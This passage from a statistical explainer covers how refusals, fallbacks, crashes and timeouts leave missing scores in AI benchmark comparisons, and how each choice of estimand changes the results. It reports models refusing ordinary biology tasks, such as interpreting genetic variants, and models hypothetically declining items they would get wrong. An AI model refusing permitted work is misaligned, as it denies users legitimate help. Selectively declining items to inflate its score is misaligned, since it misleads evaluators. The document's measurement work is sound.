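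These refusals are clearly not MCAR. They may be MAR if the analyst records each task's family, since the family nearly always predicts whether Fable 5 has a score. But recording the family doesn't help much with the 12 refused families, because Fable 5 has no scores in them to estimate the missing ones from. The difficulty check is also inconclusive. Huang and colleagues point out that a non-significant difference does not establish that scores are missing at random. Related tasks are also not independent evidence, and a task that is easy for eight other models could still be hard for Fable 5.

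The model's scores on the tasks it refused would be better evidence. Huang and colleagues say they are applying to an Anthropic programme that gives verified research organisations access to models with safeguards designed for life-science work. If the model answers more tasks with that access, its scores on the tasks it previously refused can be compared with its scores on the rest. The comparison would be informative if the different safeguards do not also change how well the model performs.

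In September 2026, the biology software company LatchBio ran a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on its own benchmarks and recorded 10,552 runs. Refusals again varied by subject. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogen biology, such as how viruses evade immunity, but never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. It also refused some tasks with less obvious risks, including interpreting human genetic variants. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

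Refusal rates also depended heavily on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. On SpatialBench-Verified, a benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, an older model, instead refused more in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Two systems can therefore be missing scores on different items simply because they use different harnesses.

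If both harnesses ran the same tasks, the model answered at least 32.5% of them in Claude Code but not in Pi. An analyst could compare the model's Claude Code scores on those tasks with its Claude Code scores on the tasks it answered in both harnesses. A large gap would suggest that the refusals in Pi were related to the missing scores, although the harness can affect performance as well as refusals.

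LatchBio also found that refusals came at two stages. On biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had blocked the prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis. Typically, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of cases it had opened a type of data file common in single-cell biology.

Whether missing scores are MAR or MNAR can depend on the stage at which a safeguard intervenes. An input filter uses only the prompt, which the analyst has for every item. Scores lost at this stage can be MAR if the analysis accounts for the prompt features that trigger the filter. A broad label such as "biology" may not capture those features. A refusal partway through can also depend on what the model has found or written. For example, a more thorough attempt by the model may be both more likely to succeed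 and more likely to trigger a safeguard. The missing scores would then have been higher than the observed ones on otherwise similar tasks, which would make them MNAR.

### Crashes and timeouts can hide failures or successes

Some crashes are unrelated to the quality of an agent's work. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had a few tasks whose containers took too long to start. No agent could attempt them, so a comparison of any two agents would lose both scores on those tasks. On some other tasks, the harness could not install agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI in the container. Terminus-2 needs no installation, so a comparison between it and Codex CLI would have only Terminus-2's score on those tasks.

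Such scores are probably MAR, because the container image is known in advance and the failure happens before the agent does anything. They are not necessarily MCAR, since tasks with large or unusual images may also be harder than average. Scores lost to a service outage that interrupts a random part of the run are more likely to be MCAR. Time stamps can help to identify an outage, because its errors should fall within a short period. The errors should also affect all kinds of item, and the same items should run normally later.

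Memory limits are more complicated because how much memory an agent needs depends partly on how it approaches the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured infrastructure error rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The rate was 5.8% when Anthropic held containers strictly to the resources specified for each task, 2.1% with three times those resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

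Although errors fell, success rates did not change significantly between the strict and threefold settings (p = 0.40). Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so the missing scores were mostly zeros, which points to data missing not at random (MNAR). If an agent solves 60% of all tasks, and the 5.8% that crash would all have failed, dropping the crashed tasks raises its score to 63.7%.

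Removing the limits altogether raised agents' scores by 6 points over the strict setting (p < 0.01). Preventing crashes can't explain most of that improvement, because the error rate had only 1.6 points left to fall beyond the threefold setting. More generous resources must also have let agents succeed on tasks they had previously finished but failed. An analyst who looks only for missing scores would overlook this effect.

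In other cases, a run that hit a limit would have succeeded with more time or memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that lifting the time and memory limits on the same benchmark raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as training a text classifier, that repeatedly timed out under the limits but were solved reliably without them. So an analyst cannot assume either that a run that hit a limit would have failed or that it would have succeeded, and the answer may differ between tasks.

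Timeouts can also affect one system much more than another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout, but the share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. The harnesses ran different models, so the harness may not be the only reason for the difference. Under the standard time limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2. Extending the limit to as much as 32 times the standard closed that gap and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5.

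Terminus-2 was therefore mostly slower rather than less capable. Whether its timeouts should count as failures depends on whether the comparison is meant to include speed. If an analyst treats them as missing, they are very unlikely to be MCAR, and they are MNAR if slow attempts would have succeeded less often than fast ones on similar tasks. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the affected items with a longer time limit. When Buchanan and colleagues used their longest limit, few timeouts remained except among small models, and the agents failed most of the still-unsolved tasks for other reasons.

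Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to choose more generous limits. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble, using 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Better infrastructure has thus removed many accidental losses of scores, and the remaining ones depend more on how particular models behave.

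The new version also dropped eight tasks, two of them because of refusals, which changes what the test measures. Every system loses those two tasks, including any that would have solved them, and the scores on the new version will look complete. Tasks can also go missing within a single evaluation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. An analyst should therefore compare the number of scored items with the size of the original test set as well as with the number of items that the evaluator ran.

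### Token limits affect systems that write at length

A token limit can remove scores very unevenly, as it did in the study of AI preferences, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Each of the eight models had 375 cells to fill. Hermes lost 30.4% of its cells, Claude lost 10.4%, Llama lost a few, and the other five models lost none. Only 5.3% of all cells were missing, but the planned analysis needed a score in every cell, so the researcher had to drop all three models, which removed 37.5% of the data.

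The cause also differed between models. Hermes often reached the token limit. Claude reached it in only 0.1% of its replies, but it refused 18.4% of the questions that called for a score and gave unreadable answers to another 14.7%. The share of usable answers also varied with the wording of the question. Across all models, 71.9% of answers were usable when prompts asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, compared with 92.3% when prompts described the intensity of an outcome in words.

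Some of the losses could be MAR, because the model and the type of question are on record. But the behaviour that makes a model's reply too long may also make its answer unusual. In a pilot, the researcher found that cut-off replies had wandered off the task, which makes MNAR more plausible. The study proposes raising the token limit and running Hermes again. If the replies that then finish give much the same answers as replies to the same questions that fitted within the old limit, MNAR becomes less of a concern.

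Another check is to look for an answer in the text of a cut-off reply. When the researcher took answers from the first line of these replies, the study's main result hardly changed. But that result still came from the five models with complete data, so it provides little evidence about Hermes.

### Failed grading leaves the answer available

Grading failures are easier to investigate than the others, because the system's answer still exists and someone else can grade it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the study of a dental hygiene coach, five judges scored the same 1,200 answers on seven metrics. Gemma left the most blanks, Qwen left 54, Granite left 7, and the two commercially hosted judges left none.

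The number of missing scores depends partly on how strict the scoring program is. The judges were supposed to choose from five levels between 0 and 1, but 671 of Qwen's scores, or 8%, fell between those levels. The researchers rounded these to the nearest level. If they had rejected them as unreadable, Qwen would have had more than 13 times as many missing scores.

Gemma's missing scores could be MAR given the metric and the prompt length, but whether an answer was cut off may also have mattered. The token limit cut off 35 of the coaches' answers, and Gemma failed to score 5 of them (14%) for completeness, compared with about 4% of all 1,200 answers. These numbers are small, but the other judges generally scored the cut-off answers lower, especially for relevance and following instructions. If Gemma fails more often on poor answers, its missing scores are MNAR unless the analyst also accounts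 for whether each answer was cut off.

Four other judges scored the answers that Gemma failed to grade, so an analyst can compare their scores on those answers with their scores on answers of similar prompt length that Gemma graded. Lower scores on the ungraded answers would be evidence that Gemma's failures depended on answer quality. The judges may make the same errors, however, so it would be safer to have human experts grade a random sample of the ungraded answers too.

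## Should a refusal count as missing, as a failure or as something else?

Take the earlier example of 1,000 items, on which A scores 76% and B scores 72%, and suppose that a safety filter now blocks A on 100 of them. Without the filter, A would have been right on 80 of those 100. B answers everything and is right on 60 of them. A's developer also offers a fallback, a second model that answers when the first one refuses, and the fallback is right on 50. An analyst could report any of these results:

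| Treatment of A's refusals | Items | A | B | Gap (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 1,000 | 68.0% | 72.0% | −4.0 | 0.008 |
| Use the fallback's answers | 1,000 | 73.0% | 72.0% | +1.0 | 0.47 |
| Switch the filter off and use A's own answers | 1,000 | 76.0% | 72.0% | +4.0 | 0.005 |
| Keep only the items both systems answered | 900 | 75.6% | 73.3% | +2.2 | 0.12 |

(The p-values also depend on how the answers overlap. Here, on the blocked items, A and B would both have been right on 55, and the fallback and B are both right on 45.)

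A is significantly worse than B if refusals count as failures, but significantly better if the filter is off. All four calculations are correct, because each one concerns a different quantity. Statisticians call the quantity an analyst wants to estimate the estimand. Analysts can't use a test to choose the estimand, so they have to choose it before running one. Picking a favourite after seeing all four results creates the same problem as testing many pairs of systems and reporting the most striking result.

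### How clinical trials handle interrupted treatment

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug, switch to another or die before the final measurement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted a guideline on this, E9(R1), in November 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The guideline advises researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial, and not to let the data collection or the method of analysis determine it.

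The guideline defines an "intercurrent event" as anything that happens after treatment starts and affects either the meaning or the existence of a measurement. It separates these events from missing data. Patients stop taking drugs in ordinary medical practice too, so researchers must decide what stopping means for the effect they want to measure. But if a trial ends before a patient's outcome is known, that outcome is missing data.

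A refusal is an intercurrent event in this sense, because users get refusals as well as evaluators. A power cut in the evaluator's data centre just causes missing data. Whether a blank score counts as missing therefore depends on the estimand. A blank left by a refusal is missing only if the analyst wants to know what the system would have scored if it had answered.

The FDA lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Four correspond to the four results above. The fifth, which counts outcomes up to the interruption, is useful for timeouts.

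### Counting refusals as failures

In a trial that records only success or failure, researchers can treat stopping a drug because of side effects as "another mode of failure". The guideline calls this a composite strategy. The equivalent for an AI system is to score a refused item as 0.

Let R_A be 1 if A answers an item and 0 if it refuses. A's score on the item is then R_A × Y_A, which is 0 for a refusal whatever Y_A would have been. Every item therefore has a score, and the paired t-test tests whether R_A × Y_A and R_B × Y_B have the same mean. Its p-value is valid under the same conditions as with complete data, including independence between items. Refusals can violate that condition because they tend to depend on the subject of an item. If the test set contains groups of related items, a filter may block a whole group at once, and the analyst may need clustered standard errors.

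Here a refusal scores zero because the definition of success counts it as a failure, so there is no missing value to guess. If the zero were a guess at what the system would have scored, a statistician could fairly call it a crude way to handle missing data, since it is the lowest possible guess.

The drawback is that the mean is now the product of two numbers, the share of items the system answers and its accuracy on those items. A system that answers 80% of items and gets 90% of them right ties with a system that answers everything and gets 72% right, although few users would find the two equally useful. An analyst who uses this rule should report both numbers. The rule also makes no sense on a test of harmful requests, where a refusal may be the correct response.

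Software can apply the rule by default, without anyone choosing it, as Inspect usually does. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safety classifier declines returns "a normal response, not an error". A scoring program may therefore treat the refusal like any wrong answer.

### Counting the fallback's answer

Trials often allow patients extra medication if they need it. Researchers can then use each patient's outcome whether or not the patient took any, which makes the extra medication part of the treatment being tested. The guideline calls this a treatment policy strategy. The equivalent for an AI system is to score A's answer when A answers and the fallback's answer when A refuses. The t-test then compares A plus its fallback with B, or with B plus its own fallback.

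A score is missing only if the fallback model also refuses. Inspect lets an evaluator list several fallback models. According to UK AISI, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers them, and if they all decline, Inspect returns the final refusal. The analyst still needs a rule for those items, such as scoring them 0. Clinical trials have the same limitation when a patient dies, because there is no later outcome to use.

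A special case arises when B is the fallback model. On the items that A's filter diverts, the same model produces both scores, so the expected difference is zero. If the filter diverts a share f of the items, then

mean difference over all items = (1 − f) × mean difference on the items A answers itself

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback and found that the fallback took over on about 8% of tasks. When f is 8%, a 5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the other tasks becomes a 4.6-point lead overall. The formula assumes that the fallback starts from the original question, but in a long agent task it may continue the first model's unfinished work.

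This strategy measures the system "as deployed", but deployments differ. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, automatically sent Fable 5's blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. For developers who had not, counting refusals as failures describes the deployed system more accurately. How often fallback occurs also depends on the subject. Anthropic states that it occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Artificial Analysis saw it more often on its own tests, mostly on science questions.

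The deployed system also changes when the developer adjusts the filter. Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, Fable 5's score on diagnosing faults from production data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on integration tasks fell by 2 points, and its score on a separate benchmark of agent tasks was almost unchanged. A deployed system's score should therefore be reported with its test date, and both systems' safeguards need to stay the same throughout a paired comparison.

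### The score the system would have had

An analyst may want to know how well A would have done if it had answered everything. Estimating this is called a hypothetical strategy, and the FDA insists that researchers say exactly which hypothetical scenario they mean. Its example is the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could describe a patient who cannot get the medication or one who does not need it.

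"If A had not refused" is just as vague. It could mean the same model with its filter switched off, the same question reworded to pass the filter, or a model with different training. Switching off the filter is the clearest of these because the model stays the same. Such a version exists for Fable 5, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes as the safeguarded version of Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators could not test it. If the model itself writes the refusal, there is no filter to switch off, and any change that makes it answer may also change how well it answers.

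With this estimand, refusals leave a real gap. A's mean score has two parts:

E(Y_A) = E(R_A × Y_A) + E((1 − R_A) × Y_A)

The first part, 0.68 in the example, comes from the items that A answered. The second, 0.08, comes from answers that nobody has seen, so an analyst without access to the unfiltered model knows only the first. Running the t-test on the remaining 900 items does not solve the problem, because it gives a gap of 2.2 points when the gap with the filter off is 4.

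The best solution is to obtain scores for the refused items, for example through a programme that gives evaluators access without the filter. Otherwise the analyst has to make an assumption about those items, and the validity of the p-value depends on it. The FDA notes that some estimands need assumptions that are harder to justify, and advises researchers to consider a different estimand or design if they cannot get a reliable estimate.

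### The items both systems answered

Researchers sometimes want to know a drug's effect only among patients who can tolerate it. The guideline calls such a group a principal stratum, and defines it by what would happen to each patient under a given treatment. In a trial with separate groups, each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can see whether a patient who tolerated the new drug would also have tolerated the old one. Researchers could compare the patients who stayed on the new drug with those who stayed on the old one, but FDA warns that this mixes the effect of the drugs with differences between the patients.

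Paired data avoid this difficulty. Both systems attempt every item, so we can see which items both answered. If refusals are the only cause of blanks, these items are the complete pairs (C = 1). The paired t-test on these pairs tests whether D has mean zero on the kind of item that both systems answer. Its p-value is approximately valid whatever caused the refusals, provided there are enough complete pairs and they are independent.

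An analyst who averages each system's scores over only the items it answered loses this advantage. In the example, A averages 75.6% on its 900 items and B averages 72.0% on all 1,000, a gap of 3.6 points. On the same 900 items, B averages 73.3%. More than a third of the gap arises because the items A refused were also harder for B.

The "answered by both" quantity has weaknesses too. The items it covers depend on both systems, so replacing B with a third system, C, also changes the items. If A beats B on one set of items and B beats C on another, A might still not beat C. There may also be very few items left. Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks, which left nothing to compare. Even on its other benchmarks, LatchBio called a numerical comparison with Opus 5 difficult, partly because the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty, and described individual tasks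 instead. In one, only Fable 5.1 noticed that a tool's default filter would let through genetic variants that were too short to count.

Another complication is that a system may refuse an item on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose that B always answers, and that A always answers 500 items but refuses the other 500 half the time. A single run will produce about 750 complete pairs, and a second run will produce a different 750. The items that A always answers have twice as much influence as the others. More generally, if q is the chance that both systems answer a given item, the average over complete pairs estimates

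E(q × D) / E(q)

This is still a well-defined quantity and the t-test is valid for it, but it is no longer the average over a fixed kind of item. The formula also assumes that whether a system refuses is unrelated to how well that attempt was going. Refusals partway through a task break this assumption if the filter tends to stop A's most thorough attempts.

Running each item several times helps identify the items that both systems reliably answer, but it takes many runs to be sure. An item that A refuses 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing no refusals in five runs.

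### What the choice did to Claude Fable 5's scores

Vals AI, a company that runs public and private benchmarks, tested Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model often refused questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With the fallback, the score was 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Under that rule, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

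Sampling noise explains little of that drop of almost 38 points, since the standard error Vals AI gives for the higher score is 1.94 points. About ninety models scored between the two figures, so whether Fable 5 beats them depends on the choice of estimand.

If the two figures come from the same run, Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all questions correctly by itself and at most 6.82% incorrectly. It therefore refused between 38% and 44% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer was between 89% and 100%. Its low score is almost entirely due to refusals, which is easy to miss in a ranking.

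On a broad collection of tests, the same choice can make little difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, as 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% when refusals count as failures.

For the next model, released in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score and, for two benchmarks, the number of tasks on which a fallback helped. This makes it possible to calculate how often Fable 5.1 succeeded on the tasks it completed alone:

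| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback help | Score with fallback | Fallback counted as failure | Success on tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

On SRE Bench, the same set of runs can be scored as 11%, 23% or 42%. Fable 5.1 might not have solved 42% of all the tasks without its filter, because the 67 tasks it completed alone may be easier than the rest. The fallback-assisted runs succeeded on only 32 of 195 tasks (16%), but that could be because those tasks were harder, the fallback models were weaker, or they had to take over partway through a task. To compare Fable 5.1 with a rival on the tasks both answered, an analyst would need the rival's scores on those 67 tasks.

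The lowest figure may understate what Fable 5.1 achieved before the filter triggered, because a task counts as fallback-assisted even if the model did most of the work.

The choice matters less in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks. It reports pass rates of 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent that refuses and produces nothing scores 0. But Claude Code automatically switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused, so the 22.0% includes work by Opus 4.8.

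Sun and colleagues do not separate the two models' work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* does, and gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted. It compares the 22.8% with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The GPT-5.5 figure may cover the same tasks, but the Opus 4.8 figure matches that model's pass rate on the full set. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may therefore be partly due to a difference between tasks.

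The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which does not fit its other numbers. Pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% average to 22.0% only if the filter diverted about 15% of tasks, so the 35% may count something else. At 15%, counting diverted tasks as failures would lower Fable 5's pass rate to about 19%. With roughly 150 public tasks, and if Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on a fifth of them, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.6 points. None of these choices would give either system a significant lead. (The figures also describe an older set of tasks, since Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, now lists a version 1.1 with 122 tasks.)

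### Which quantity suits which purpose

Someone choosing a system for everyday work should usually count refusals as failures, because a refusal leaves the user without an answer. If the product has a fallback that answers instead, the score with the fallback is a better guide. In both cases, the test items should resemble the user's own questions. Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond is relevant to a biologist who uses the API without a fallback, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse an accountant's questions.

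A safety assessor may need the score without refusals. If the question is whether a model could help someone make a weapon, counting refusals as failures could make a dangerous model look incapable, and someone might get around the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the filter describes a version of the model that the public cannot reach. This is a good reason not to use that score when choosing a product, but it does not make the score less useful for assessing risk. The assessor can test the filter separately.

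Comparing the systems only on items both answered is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether one model reasons better than the other on tasks neither refuses, and to a user whose questions rarely trigger a filter. An analyst should describe the result as a comparison on those items and report how many items each system refused.

A crash caused by the evaluator is different, because it is not evidence about either system and no user will experience it. If the evaluator cannot rerun the item, the score is missing under all four estimands.

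A single evaluation can combine these rules. The FDA expects researchers to use different strategies for different events, as long as they record why each event happened. For example, an evaluator could count refusals as failures, rerun items lost to a server fault, and score whatever an agent had produced when time ran out. That last rule resembles the guideline's fifth strategy, and Sun and colleagues used it for runs that reached their five-hour limit. Those runs made up 3.8% of the total and averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others, so dropping them would have raised the averages slightly.

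If evaluators record which model answered each item, readers can use the same runs to calculate the score with fallback, the score with refusals counted as failures, and the comparison on items both systems answered. Estimating the score the system would have had without refusals still requires new data or further assumptions. Inspect helps by storing the policy area behind a classifier's refusal, such as biology or cybersecurity. Claude Code is less convenient because it recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

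## When is the test on complete pairs valid for the whole test set?

A paired t-test on the complete pairs compares the systems only on the items that both completed. Often we want to know whether their means are equal on the whole test set.

The test on complete pairs is valid for the whole test set only if, when the systems are equally good, the paired difference D is uncorrelated with whether an item is complete. This condition can hold even if most of the missing scores come from hard items, as long as hard items do not favour one system over the other.

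### The covariance condition

Dropping incomplete items changes the null hypothesis from E[D] = 0 to E[D | C = 1] = 0. To see how the two are related, consider the product C × D, which equals D on complete pairs (where C = 1) and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is

E[CD] = P(C = 1) × E[D | C = 1]

The mean of C is P(C = 1), so by the definition of covariance

Cov(C, D) = E[CD] − P(C = 1) × E[D]

Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by P(C = 1) gives

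E[D | C = 1] − E[D] = Cov(C, D) / P(C = 1)

The left side is the bias from dropping items. If the systems are equally good on the whole test set, E[D] is zero, and the mean difference on complete pairs is zero only if the covariance is zero. When the covariance is zero, the p-value is approximately valid for the whole test set, under the same conditions as with complete data. Otherwise, the difference among the complete pairs is real, and the t-test will detect it with enough items.

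The bias can also be written without a covariance:

E[D | C = 1] − E[D] = P(C = 0) × (E[D | C = 1] − E[D | C = 0])

The bias from dropping items is the share of items dropped, times the difference between system A's average lead over system B on the kept items and its average lead on the dropped ones. If an analyst drops 20% of items, and A's lead is 10 points larger on the kept items than on the dropped ones, the bias is 2 points in A's favour.

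Survey statisticians use the same equation for polls, where people who do not respond correspond to items without a score. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that the equation is exact and needs no assumptions, because it only rewrites the error. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, start from it to treat selection bias as a missing-data problem.

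Because D is Y_A − Y_B, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(C, D) = Cov(C, Y_A) − Cov(C, Y_B)

If scores are missing completely at random (MCAR), both parts are zero and the test is valid. But MCAR is not necessary for validity. When scores are missing mainly from hard items, both parts are positive, and they cancel if difficulty affects the two systems equally.

The covariance also needs to be zero only when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a grader reads both systems' answers side by side and returns no verdict on half the items that both got wrong. D is zero on all of those items, so if the systems tie on the whole test set, they also tie on the complete pairs. The test is therefore valid even though whether a score is missing depends on its value. If the systems differ, the estimated gap changes slightly. In the earlier example, where A leads by 40 items out of 1,000 and both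 systems fail 160, losing 80 of the shared failures raises the gap from 4.0 to about 4.3 percentage points.

### Four cases in which the systems are equally good

In each case below, A and B answer 1,000 items and have the same true mean score, 0.74, so the null hypothesis is true for the whole test set. Each answer is scored right or wrong, and before any scores go missing, the two systems' scores differ on 20% of items. The last column shows how often a paired t-test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis.

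| How scores go missing | Complete pairs | A on complete pairs | B on complete pairs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system crashes at random | 810 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 5% |
| A refuses flagged items, on which the systems are equally good | 800 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 5% |
| A refuses flagged items, on which it is better than B | 800 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 24% |
| A declines half the items it would get wrong | 870 | 85.1% | 79.3% | 98% |

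**Random crashes.** Each system crashes on 10% of items, independently of the other system and of the items, so both have a score on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items. The covariance is zero, so the error rate stays at 5%. The missing scores only reduce precision. The standard error grows by a factor of 1/√0.81, or about 11%. If a shared outage made both systems crash on the same 10% of items, 900 pairs would remain and the standard error would grow by only 5%.

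**Refusals on items that are harder for both systems.** A safety filter flags 200 items, and A refuses all of them. Both systems would score 0.80 on the 800 ordinary items and 0.50 on the flagged ones, so each would have an overall mean of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74. The missing scores are not a random subset, because A would have scored 0.30 lower on the flagged items. But B's mean is also 0.30 lower on those items, so the systems tie on the complete pairs just as they would on the whole test set, and the test is valid.

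The analyst can still go wrong by averaging each system over its own scored items. A then scores 80% on 800 items and B scores 74% on 1,000, which gives A a false lead of 6 points. An unpaired test on those two averages would find a significant difference about 90% of the time. This mistake is easy to make when comparing two published accuracies, because the reader may not notice that they cover different items.

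**Refusals on items where A is stronger.** A again refuses the 200 flagged items, but now it scores 0.78 on ordinary items and would score 0.58 on flagged ones. B scores 0.80 and 0.50 as before, so both systems' overall means are still 0.74. The complete pairs include only the ordinary items, where A is 2 points worse, and omit the flagged items, where it would have been 8 points better. The t-test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about 24% of the time, nearly always in B's favour. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, it does so about 98% of the time.

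Averaging each system over its own scored items gives an error in the opposite direction. A scores 78% on its 800 items and B scores 74% on all 1,000, so A seems to lead by 4 points.

We cannot detect this problem from the recorded scores. They would be the same if A would have scored 0.48 on the flagged items, in which case B really would be 2 points better overall. Knowing which items are flagged does not help, because A has no scores on any of them.

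**Refusals when A would be wrong.** A declines half of the 260 items it would get wrong, perhaps because it can partly tell when it doesn't know the answer. If A answered every item, both systems would be right on 640 items, only A on 100, only B on 100, and neither on 160. A's refusals remove 50 of the items that only B gets right and 80 of those that neither gets right. Among the 870 complete pairs, only A is right on 100 and only B on 50. A seems to lead by 50/870, or 5.7 points, and the test rejects the null hypothesis about 98% of the time.

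Pairing reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because A's refusals depend on its own answers rather than on a difficulty that both systems share. If the analyst instead averaged each system over its own scored items, A would seem to lead by 11.1 points.

The same behaviour can hide a real difference. Suppose B would score 80% and A 72%, with 160 items that only B gets right and 80 that only A gets right. If A declines half the items it would get wrong, 80 of each kind remain. The systems then tie on the complete pairs, although B is 8 points better on the whole test set.

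### How the bias becomes a false positive

The error rates in the table follow from how far the bias shifts the t statistic. Let δ be the true mean of D among complete pairs, σ its standard deviation there, and m the number of complete pairs. When m is large, t behaves approximately like a standard normal variable plus a constant:

λ = δ√m / σ

A test at the 5% level rejects when t is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the probability of a rejection is

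Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−λ − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the systems are equally good on the whole test set, every such rejection is a false positive. The probability depends only on the size of the shift:

| Shift in t | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 5% | 8% | 17% | 52% | 85% | 98% |

When A refuses flagged items on which it is stronger, δ is −0.02. The systems disagree on 20% of the 800 complete pairs, so σ is about 0.447 and the standard error is 0.447/√800, or 0.0158. The shift is −0.02/0.0158 = −1.27, which gives an error rate of 24%. When A declines half the items it would get wrong, δ is 0.0575 and the standard error is 0.0139, so the shift is 4.1.

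With 800 complete pairs and 20% disagreement, even a one-point bias doubles the error rate to about 10%.

More data makes the problem worse because the standard error shrinks as items are added while the bias stays the same. With ten times as many items, the shift grows by a factor of √10, from −1.27 to −4.0. The t-test then more reliably detects a real difference on the items both systems answered, but it is a mistake to read this as a difference on the whole test set.

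A shortcut gives the approximate shift from the number of dropped items. Let ρ be the correlation between C and D over all items. If D has a similar spread on complete pairs and on the full set, then

λ ≈ ρ × √(number of dropped items)

For the flagged items on which A is stronger, ρ is about −0.089 and A refuses 200 items, which again gives −1.27. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the error rate to about 6% with 10 missing items, 17% with 100, and 89% with 1,000. The problem can therefore matter even when the missing items are a small percentage of a very large test.

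Polls are an extreme example, because almost everyone's answer is missing. Meng estimated that the correlation between responding to a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. But an estimate of Trump's vote share from 2.3 million such responses would be no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 400 people, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found the same pattern in a 60,000-person survey before the 2024 election. The error in Trump's share was within the usual margin in small states such as Wyoming and Vermont, but more than ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as Texas and California. The shortcut gives a similar figure for Texas, where about 11.4 million people voted. The square root of 11.4 million is roughly 3,400, and multiplying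 it by −0.003, the average correlation Chooi found after adjusting for turnout, gives a shift of about −10 standard errors.

The effect of random crashes does not accumulate in this way. In any one test set, they usually remove a few more of one system's wins than the other's, so the correlation is rarely exactly zero. Kim and Wang show that when every unit has the same chance of selection, the expected squared correlation shrinks in proportion as the population grows. In the example with 1,000 items, random crashes typically move the gap by about 0.7 points in either direction. The 11% increase in the standard error accounts for this extra variation.

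### Why "missing at random" is not enough

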